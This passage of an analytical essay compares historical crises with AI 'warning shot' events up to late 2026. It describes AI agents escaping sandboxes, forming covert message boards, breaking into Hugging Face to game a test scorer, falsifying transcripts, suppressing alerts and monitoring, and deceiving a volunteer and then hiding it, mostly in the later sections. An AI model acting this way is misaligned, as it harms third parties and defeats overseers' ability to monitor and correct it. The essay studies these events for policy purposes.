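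Berg's pause was easier to keep. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and an experiment that waited a year would still be worth doing. Berg thought this explained much of the pause's success. In 2008 he advised scientists worried about a new field to agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. AI had reached that point well before 2023. The biologists worried mainly about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, so their success did not extend to deliberate misuse.

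### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the evidence was still largely theoretical. On 22 March 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and protect the ozone layer without agreeing to any cuts. On 16 May three British scientists published measurements showing a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring.

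In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. The Antarctic ozone hole may have had less to do with this limit than it appears. Governments had made only a vague promise in the Vienna Convention, before scientists reported the hole, but they had also agreed then to resume talks on CFCs and aim for a protocol in 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not driven the talks. Scientists did not yet know what caused it, so the negotiators deliberately set it aside. Strong evidence that CFCs were to blame came from research flights over Antarctica, whose results scientists reported two weeks after the signing.

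The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed. She argued that the hole, though nobody officially relied on it, created a sense of crisis that made precaution easier to defend. Both accounts could be partly right. Without the hole, governments would probably still have agreed on a protocol in 1987, but perhaps a weaker one. The discovery had a clearer effect after 1987, once scientists had traced the damage to CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the gases out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

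Companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to compete well in the market for replacements. AI companies have nothing comparable to sell if governments restrict their most capable models. The order of events would be easier to copy for AI. Governments agreed on a forum, a research programme and a date for the next talks before they agreed on any cuts, so they already had a way to negotiate a response when alarming evidence arrived.

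### Sputnik moments

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms, sent out radio beeps and harmed nobody. Many Americans were frightened because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. Within a year the US government founded the space agency NASA and the military research agency ARPA, which later paid for much of the early work on AI. Congress had resisted federal aid to education for years, but in 1958 it passed a large programme once supporters could present it as national defence.

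The shock gave a misleading picture of the balance of power. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the end of 1961, American satellites had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it had already started to build many more missiles.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor and former head of Google China, used the phrase "Sputnik moment" for AI in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game invented in China. By Kai-Fu Lee's account, more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in China, and the authorities stopped the live broadcasts. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

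Officials could hardly have written a plan for the whole economy in the weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, though the timing suggests a connection. The government had listed AI among its industrial priorities in 2015, and American reports on AI policy in 2016 had given Chinese officials another reason to hurry. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent for senior people who already favoured it. It did not lead them to consider whether a program that could beat any human at Go might one day be hard to control, although the plan contains some passages on safety and ethics.

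The United States had a similar shock in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed almost as well as the best American systems and had apparently cost much less to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

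Washington turned against AI regulation before DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic on the stock market, so DeepSeek doesn't explain the turn. Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January, the day R1 came out, and three days later he ordered a plan to secure American dominance in AI. The panic came after both decisions. DeepSeek had a more direct effect on narrower measures. Several states and federal agencies banned its app from government devices, and members of Congress cited DeepSeek to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. It also gave opponents of regulation an example to use against anyone who proposed slowing down.

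None of these three shocks hurt anyone, and each revealed what a rival could do. A warning shot could have the same effect if people mainly notice what the AI can do.

### How far can six cases take us?

| Case | Harm | Main response | What was ready | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (from 2019) | At least 20 million deaths | A treaty after five years, still not open for ratification; US limits on risky virus research after six | A list of dangerous experiments from 2004 | Huge harm doesn't guarantee a quick response |
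| Thalidomide (1957–61) | About 10,000 damaged children, few of them in the US | US drug law in October 1962, three months after the story broke | A bill about drug prices | A scandal can rescue a stalled bill and change its purpose |
| Titanic (1912) | About 1,500 deaths | Convention after 21 months, which war kept from taking effect | Radio and lifeboats, but outdated rules | National rules may have to come before a treaty |
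| Asilomar (1975) | None known | A voluntary pause in 1974, then guidelines in 1976 | A small field that relied on public grants | Early caution is possible where few people have to agree |
| Ozone (1985) | Damage mostly still to come | Montreal Protocol after 28 months | A convention and a date for more talks | Talks can begin before the evidence is complete |
| Sputnik (1957) | None | New agencies and an arms build-up within a few years | Plans for missiles and for aid to education | A display of ability can speed up a race |

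Like the nuclear accidents and the Exxon Valdez spill, these cases suggest that preparation matters more than the number of deaths. But people remember most of them because changes followed. Suppose 100 alarming events occur and 10 lead to new rules. If people remember nine of those 10 and nine of the other 90, half of the events they remember will have led to new rules, compared with one in ten of all the events.

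The forgotten events include near misses that made people less careful. Few people who cite the Titanic as a warning mention the earlier warning of the liner Republic, which sank after a collision off the coast of Massachusetts in January 1909. Like the Titanic, it had too few lifeboats, but it called for help by radio, and its boats ferried people to other ships in several trips. Almost everyone survived. Many in the shipping business concluded that a modern ship needed lifeboats only to carry passengers to rescue ships. Three years later, the Titanic sank before its rescuers arrived.

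COVID-19 is less open to this objection because it would be famous however governments had responded, so it is a fairer test than thalidomide or the Titanic. But it is only one event, and people can choose the part of the response that supports their view. Someone who looked only at vaccines would think the world had responded brilliantly, because scientists developed them in under a year when most experts had expected it to take at least two.

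It is also hard to measure how much any one event contributed, because historians can only estimate what would have happened without it. Kefauver's bill, the timetable for ozone talks and the Chinese government's interest in AI all existed before the shocks that usually get the credit. A better study would choose events by size, without looking at what followed, and count how many led to new rules. It could include every oil spill above a certain volume, for example, or every laboratory leak that infected someone. Even then, we would learn little about how people respond to a danger that most of them have never seen cause a disaster.

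## Which earlier AI events were called alarms, and what followed?

People had been calling AI events alarms for years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The events proposed as fire alarms were mostly feats that someone had named in advance as a sign of AGI, while proposed warning shots were incidents in which an AI misbehaved or helped criminals. Most of these events led to very little change. The largest response, in 2023, followed the release of two products rather than a disaster.

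### Chess, Go and the Turing test

AISafety.info lists several tasks that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent, including chess, Go, the Turing test and driving. It traces the idea about chess back to Edgar Allan Poe, who correctly argued that the Turk, a famous chess-playing "machine", was a fraud. His reasoning was that no pure machine could handle the game. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. By the time Deep Blue won in 1997, he had concluded that chess required less thought than he had supposed.

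Yudkowsky had said in advance, though only in private conversation, that a sudden jump in a neural network's strength at Go would be a sign of short timelines. In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0, he wrote that this was such a sign and that Deep Blue had not been. He estimated that the result had come at least a decade ahead of the trend. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed in a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with objections. Etzioni credited AlphaGo to the people who had built it and pointed out that its successor had hardly broadened its scope since 2017.

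AI researchers as a group did not become steadily more alarmed after AlphaGo. The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which Yudkowsky cited, took place a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It put the date by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task at about 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which new respondents gave 2060. The combined forecast of the 49 researchers who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076. Nobody ran the same survey just before AlphaGo's victories, so forecasts may have already shifted by the time of the first survey.

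In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Etzioni thought a machine would pass too late for it to be a warning, because human-level AI would already have arrived. But machines passed the test in stages. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa fooled about a third of its judges, which Scientific American called a shallow victory.

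Ten years later, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that after five minutes of conversation, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder version, in which the judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a humanlike character, as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4o, one of the baselines, was picked 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s.

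Someone could say that machines first passed the Turing test in 2014, 2024 or 2025, or that they haven't passed it yet because five minutes is too short. With so much room for disagreement about the date, passing the test can't work as an alarm that creates common knowledge. The 2024 study also suggested that style and emotional tone mattered more to the judges than intelligence in the usual sense, so the test may not have measured what Turing hoped.

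Etzioni proposed better signs, which he called canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. His canaries were AI that sets its own learning problems, human-level driving, AI doctors, and a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. Less than three years later, ChatGPT could easily discuss the trophy. Etzioni had expected "ample time" to design safeguards after a canary appeared, but *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that some of his signs would come when human-level AI was already near. It compares waiting for them to waiting for a local outbreak before paying for disease control.

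### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. AISafety.info notes that some people saw ChatGPT as having some characteristics of a fire alarm. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* suggested that the alarm first rang privately, in a DeepMind building in 2017 or perhaps an OpenAI building in 2020, and was now "going off all over Microsoft". ChatGPT was more public than these earlier events, because anyone could try it and see that others were trying it too.

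The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause was dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, although he had registered a new AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter's date.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the worst risks seriously. This was a deliberate attempt to build something like the alarm that Yudkowsky had said did not exist. Signatories did not have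 to endorse any specific action, which must have made the statement easier to sign.

Eight days later, Britain announced that it would host a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models, and several companies agreed to let governments test theirs before release. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The European Union had been working on an AI law since 2021, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models before they reached a deal in December.

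Researchers' forecasts also moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Researchers had put that date at about 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the forecast moved by roughly one year in six years and then by 13 years in one. A change of wording is unlikely to explain this, because the questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). However, the 2022 survey had only 738 respondents, so the two groups may have differed.

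The same researchers didn't expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116, although that was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. They thought powerful AI was nearer, but the median researcher still gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. We would expect this if they had mainly learned how fast AI was improving. Hofstadter reacted more strongly, saying in 2023 that large language models had upset his beliefs about the mind and that he found them terrifying.

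The American public became more worried within months. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). Pew surveyed 11,201 adults in August for the 2023 figure, and its researcher Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld that a 14-point rise in eight months was notable. We can't tell from these surveys how much of the rise came from the public warnings and how much from people using the chatbots or worrying about their jobs.

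### What was left by 2025

Public concern lasted longer than the political response. In June 2025 Pew still found half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. By then Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. The follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025 was mostly about investment, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Both kept their testing institutes but removed "safety" from their names. The European rules for general-purpose models did begin to apply in August 2025, but they don't stop anyone from training a larger model.

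2023 comes close to being a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm. Ministers could mention extinction from AI without ruining their careers, and could point to the signatures of the people building it. But embarrassment was only one of the obstacles to acting. A person who leaves a smoky room gives up very little, whereas a company that stopped training in 2023 would have lost customers to a rival. How freely officials could voice concern also depended on who was in office, because an election could replace superiors who approved of caution with ones who disapproved of it.

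His law of continued failure looks too pessimistic for that year, since governments that had done very little about advanced AI built testing institutes within months. The institutes were the easiest measures to agree on, as the early nuclear conventions had been after Chernobyl, and governments found it much harder to restrict anything.

### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

AISafety.info suggested that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, could serve as a fire alarm if people agreed in advance on what it would mean. People never made that agreement, but *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a smaller one between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

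Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The change roughly doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating the medal as about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. He would also raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. He would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, meaning a factor of two, because Yudkowsky had thought the medal twice as likely as he had. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his own hunch about a field he had never worked in.

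In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the computers took up to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a Gemini model read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the students' time limit, exactly enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded its work. Two days before Google's announcement, OpenAI had announced the same score for its own model, whose work was graded by three former medallists. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) notes that only Google had officially entered.

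An online prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. One person who had followed the bet admitted losing track of what the two men's underlying disagreement was. The bet worked as a forecast but didn't do much to settle that disagreement.

Other reactions varied widely. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes becoming "more freaked out" on looking into the details, partly because the companies had used fairly general methods. Musk called the result "borderline trivial" for AI. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes of format, such as letting a team leader submit only the best of six attempts, can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand.

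Within three weeks, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were weak evidence of progress. The exam's difficulty was unusually uneven. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or lower on a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, and Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, because each model had one chance to submit and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

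That seems a fair reading of the mathematics, but it shows a problem with using an exam as an alarm, since whether AI crossed the line depended partly on which problems the organisers chose. A rule requiring, say, a solution to a problem above a certain difficulty could have allowed for this, but people would have had to agree on that rule too. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* asked how anyone could use winning such a bet to change other people's minds. The medals did not lead to another letter, statement or summit like those of 2023.

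### Four incidents before July 2026

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4 and sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened users who had published its secret instructions. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges because long ones seemed to confuse the model. Governments hardly reacted. The pause letter appeared the next month, but it asked companies to stop at the level of GPT-4 and didn't mention Sydney.

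In Gwern's account of the aftermath, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated the threats as a bug that engineers could patch. Users set Sydney's words to music and joked about them, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". By that summer Sydney had become a curiosity, and people found that they could call up a similar character from a new Meta model, probably because the model had learned from online copies of the original conversations.

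The second incident was the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which hackers used Claude to carry out most of the operation. Anthropic said they had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. It closed their accounts and told the victims and the authorities. The report made front pages, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says the sense of urgency disappeared in less than a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

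Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says that AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence, and gained control of the state of Jalisco's computer systems. In May 2026 the security firm Dragos reported that the attacker had also broken into a large city's water utility. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in the equipment that runs the water supply, but Claude identified it as a valuable target and planned a way in. The attempt to reach that equipment failed. The essay calls the episode the biggest warning shot up to that time and says that the press and policy-makers barely noticed it.

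In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. In one test, someone asked an early version to try to escape its sandbox and message a researcher. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its escape on public web pages. Because nobody was harmed, AISafety.info would count this as a warning shot only in a broad sense.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software. American financial officials called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger to their systems. People in government were mainly worried about what criminals could do with such a model, and the unrequested posts attracted much less attention.

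### Why did most of them pass?

| Event | Visible harm | Who explained it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Very little | Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies | A summit, testing institutes and new rules, some of which later governments undid |
| Sydney | A few upset users | Reporters, while Microsoft treated it as a bug | A limit on long conversations |
| Olympiad gold | None | Google and OpenAI | An argument among specialists |
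| Espionage campaign | A few successful break-ins | Anthropic, in a separate report | Front pages and one shared hearing |
| Mexican agencies | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Mostly outside security firms | Very little |
| Mythos Preview's escape | None | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Little about the escape itself |

Gwern expects people to dismiss warning shots because an AI that tries to deceive or threaten people and fails will seem clumsy, or even adorable, like a small child who coldly promises to kill you. People laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent adults. Nobody has that assurance about AI, so a better comparison would be the parent of a large, violent teenager who has never learned self-control. But it is easier to laugh, and once everyone has laughed at the first threat, it is hard to take the next one seriously.

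He adds a second mechanism, which safety researchers call the normalization of deviance. Before most big industrial accidents, workers see several things go wrong without serious consequences. They have reasons to keep going, and each near miss makes the next fault seem more ordinary. Investigators find the warnings afterwards because by then they know what to look for. People can also take near misses as reassurance, as in the hurricane experiments. Some argue, for example, that the many near misses of the Cold War show it was never likely to end in nuclear war.

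Sydney and the Mythos test both fit this account well. But the Mexican intrusions did a great deal of harm and passed just as quietly, so a lack of harm can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT had done very little damage when it led to the biggest response. Gwern's more general point, that an event is a warning shot only if people conclude that it is one, does cover Mexico. Readers could easily conclude that criminals, who break into government computers every year, had found a better tool. To see the intrusions as a warning about AI itself, they had to notice that Claude had chosen the water system as a target without being told to.

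The olympiad bet weakens his charge that the idea is circular. Three years beforehand, Christiano named the event, his odds and how strongly he would react, and he later accepted the result. People could do the same for incidents, but this would bind only those who had agreed to it, and most of the people who might need persuading never write such predictions down.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers a different explanation. Its author was unnerved that Washington treated the attack on Hugging Face as a surprise after nine months of similar events, and suspects that officials paid attention to this one because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. The author also blames policy specialists, and accepts a share of the blame, for showing officials graphs of AI's progress and hoping the graphs would need no explanation. A decision-maker who knows little about computers needs a clear,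 detailed story from someone with authority.

This fits Mexico, where the details came from lesser-known security firms and Anthropic never issued a prominent alert about the case. It also fits the Mythos escape, since the test was described in a 244-page document that few officials will read. It helps explain 2023 too, when the warning came from the scientists and executives most involved with the technology. Sydney made a vivid story, but no authority backed it, because Microsoft had good reason to play the episode down.

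The espionage campaign is a harder case. Anthropic publicized it prominently and in detail, but it was out of the news by the new year. Two of the most powerful AI companies were behind the olympiad medals, and the argument still stayed among specialists. So an authority can put an event on the front page but can't keep it there. In political scientists' terms, the companies supplied a problem, but in 2025 Washington had little interest in regulating AI and no bill close to passing. AI companies are also an unusual kind of authority, because their warnings about how powerful their models are can sound like advertising.

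Presentation is also hard to separate from seriousness. Companies are likely to publicise the incidents that alarm them most, so the prominent cases may have drawn a stronger response because they were more serious. The August essay concedes part of this, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which made the attack more serious than the incidents at Anthropic. The six events are too few and too different to settle the question. A cleaner comparison would need two similar incidents, one that a company announced prominently and one that it left in an appendix.

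## Did the attack on Hugging Face work as a warning shot?

OpenAI gave the attack on Hugging Face the publicity that the Mexican intrusions had lacked. On 26 August 2026 it published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. METR and Redwood Research, which had sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices, published their own analysis the same day. The two documents are 37 and 91 pages long (Fortune, 2026).

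### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

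Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with its safeguards on.

The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. On 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help on a server that agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and replied, and the server became a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

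Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early reports said that they wanted to steal the answers, but they already had them. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026). They had also read a paper about the test, and believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

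The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that no customer data had left his company. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

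Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few called the attack unethical and refused to join. Agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, but only in small tests that were easy to notice. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

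### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It removed the intruders, called the FBI, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, without knowing whose it was. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring picked up strange activity on its own network. The next day OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled some because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

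OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, during training, and late that month a team at the company saw them using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents built a new message board the next day. The people in charge of the repair had not understood that agents were communicating.

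OpenAI also had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that the attack felt like "a big warning shot" from the outside, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, cautions that this account comes from one anonymous person in one outlet. But it fits OpenAI's own timeline. It also fits a *Financial Times* report, which Saunders cites too, that people had warned the company its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

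This counts against the hope Hubinger and Shah expressed to Soares that warning shots would work by persuading AI companies directly. The staff who saw the message board in May understood the technology better than any legislator, but the tests continued. In July the agents did much the same things again, this time to another company, which made the attack public. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI could already have learned most of what it needed to know.

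The outside investigation can't explain why OpenAI failed to act. OpenAI excluded questions about its safeguards and its own response, and the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from the company itself. OpenAI also chose the period that METR and Redwood could study, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it says that some of its editorial decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The findings about what the agents did are well supported by more than a thousand transcripts, although the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read them.

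### Loss of control or a badly built test?

Yoshua Bengio and a scientific panel backed by the United Nations saw the ingredients of loss of control in such behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, made a similar case to Kahn and Forlini (2026) the day after OpenAI's disclosure, in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. He said that no human was directing the agents, nobody had intended the attack, and it did real harm.

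Others objected to this language. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks that words such as "rogue" lead people to confuse a faulty reward on an assigned task with autonomy. Common Dreams reports her remarks alongside those of people who saw a "quintessential warning shot". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but treats the incidents as serious. Security specialists tended to blame the test environment. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties ...".

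In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. He also argues that journalists and researchers spread panic by repeating the industry's account of how powerful its products are. He is right that weak containment made the attack possible and that METR was not allowed to examine the safeguards. But his claim that the agents were coordinating as instructed conflicts with METR's finding that OpenAI meant them to be isolated from one another.

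The evidence also counts against the claim that the agents only did what they were asked. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company. Redwood Research found that under the public version of ExploitGym's instructions, reaching the goal through an unrelated flaw does not count. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it used, but some agents described the attack in their own reasoning as outside their task.

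Both sides can be right, because containment and alignment are separate defences and both failed. If a shop leaves its till open overnight and a cleaner empties it, the shop needs a better lock and has a reason not to trust the cleaner. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

Which failure gets attention matters because each suggests different rules. The law professor Kate Klonick argues that OpenAI's account also served as an advertisement, because it described a product so capable that it hacked a real company by accident. She thinks fear of an unstoppable machine leads legislators to propose an off switch, when the evidence points to an ordinary company cutting corners. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) prefers compulsory incident reports, outside audits and liability for harm to third parties, none of which requires believing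 that AI is about to escape. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also blamed haste when she spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had doubted that capable models would necessarily escape human control, partly changed their minds. The Indian Express reports that they now think companies have applied basic controls less well than they had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. They still don't think humans are losing control. The agents were trying to finish tasks that people had set, and people could intervene.

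This seems the best reading of what happened in July. Loss of control means that people cannot readily stop an AI, and OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after it noticed the problem. But it took more than a week to notice, and it was still finding and shutting down a version of the same model family on 29 July. Agents that hid better or tried to keep running would have had a long head start.

The lack of serious damage reassured some people, as near misses often do. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking this kind of comfort, and compares him to a patient with early cancer who decides that cancer can't be so bad because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that AI will keep getting more dangerous, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. However, the attack did little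 damage mainly because the agents were looking for information about a test. No safeguard at OpenAI limited what they took from Hugging Face, so the fact that they took so little is no reason to feel safer.

### The incidents that came out afterwards

Several companies and one government body disclosed similar behaviour over the following months. At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

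At Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent in a hacking test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to persuade a real volunteer to approve the code. When somebody challenged this in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki in the spring and used it to help each other with tasks. At one point they posed as an administrator by replacing one letter of the administrator's name with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Techdirt says OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

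In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour and announced a system for reporting them. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In November California's attorney general said that OpenAI had told his office about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents in testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's account of the complaint, *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). Not all of the 80-plus incidents were cyberattacks.

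The British case is the most disturbing of these, because the agent deceived a real person and then hid the evidence. It was much less famous than the attack on Hugging Face.

### What AI companies did

OpenAI stopped all work with the experimental model by 25 July and locked its files away. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models it planned to release. It moved staff to security and alignment, and began to require automatic monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must now pause the work.

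The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its report on 26 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the run restarted two days later. The company began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Even a short pause costs money and delays products, which is evidence against the theory that the whole episode was marketing.

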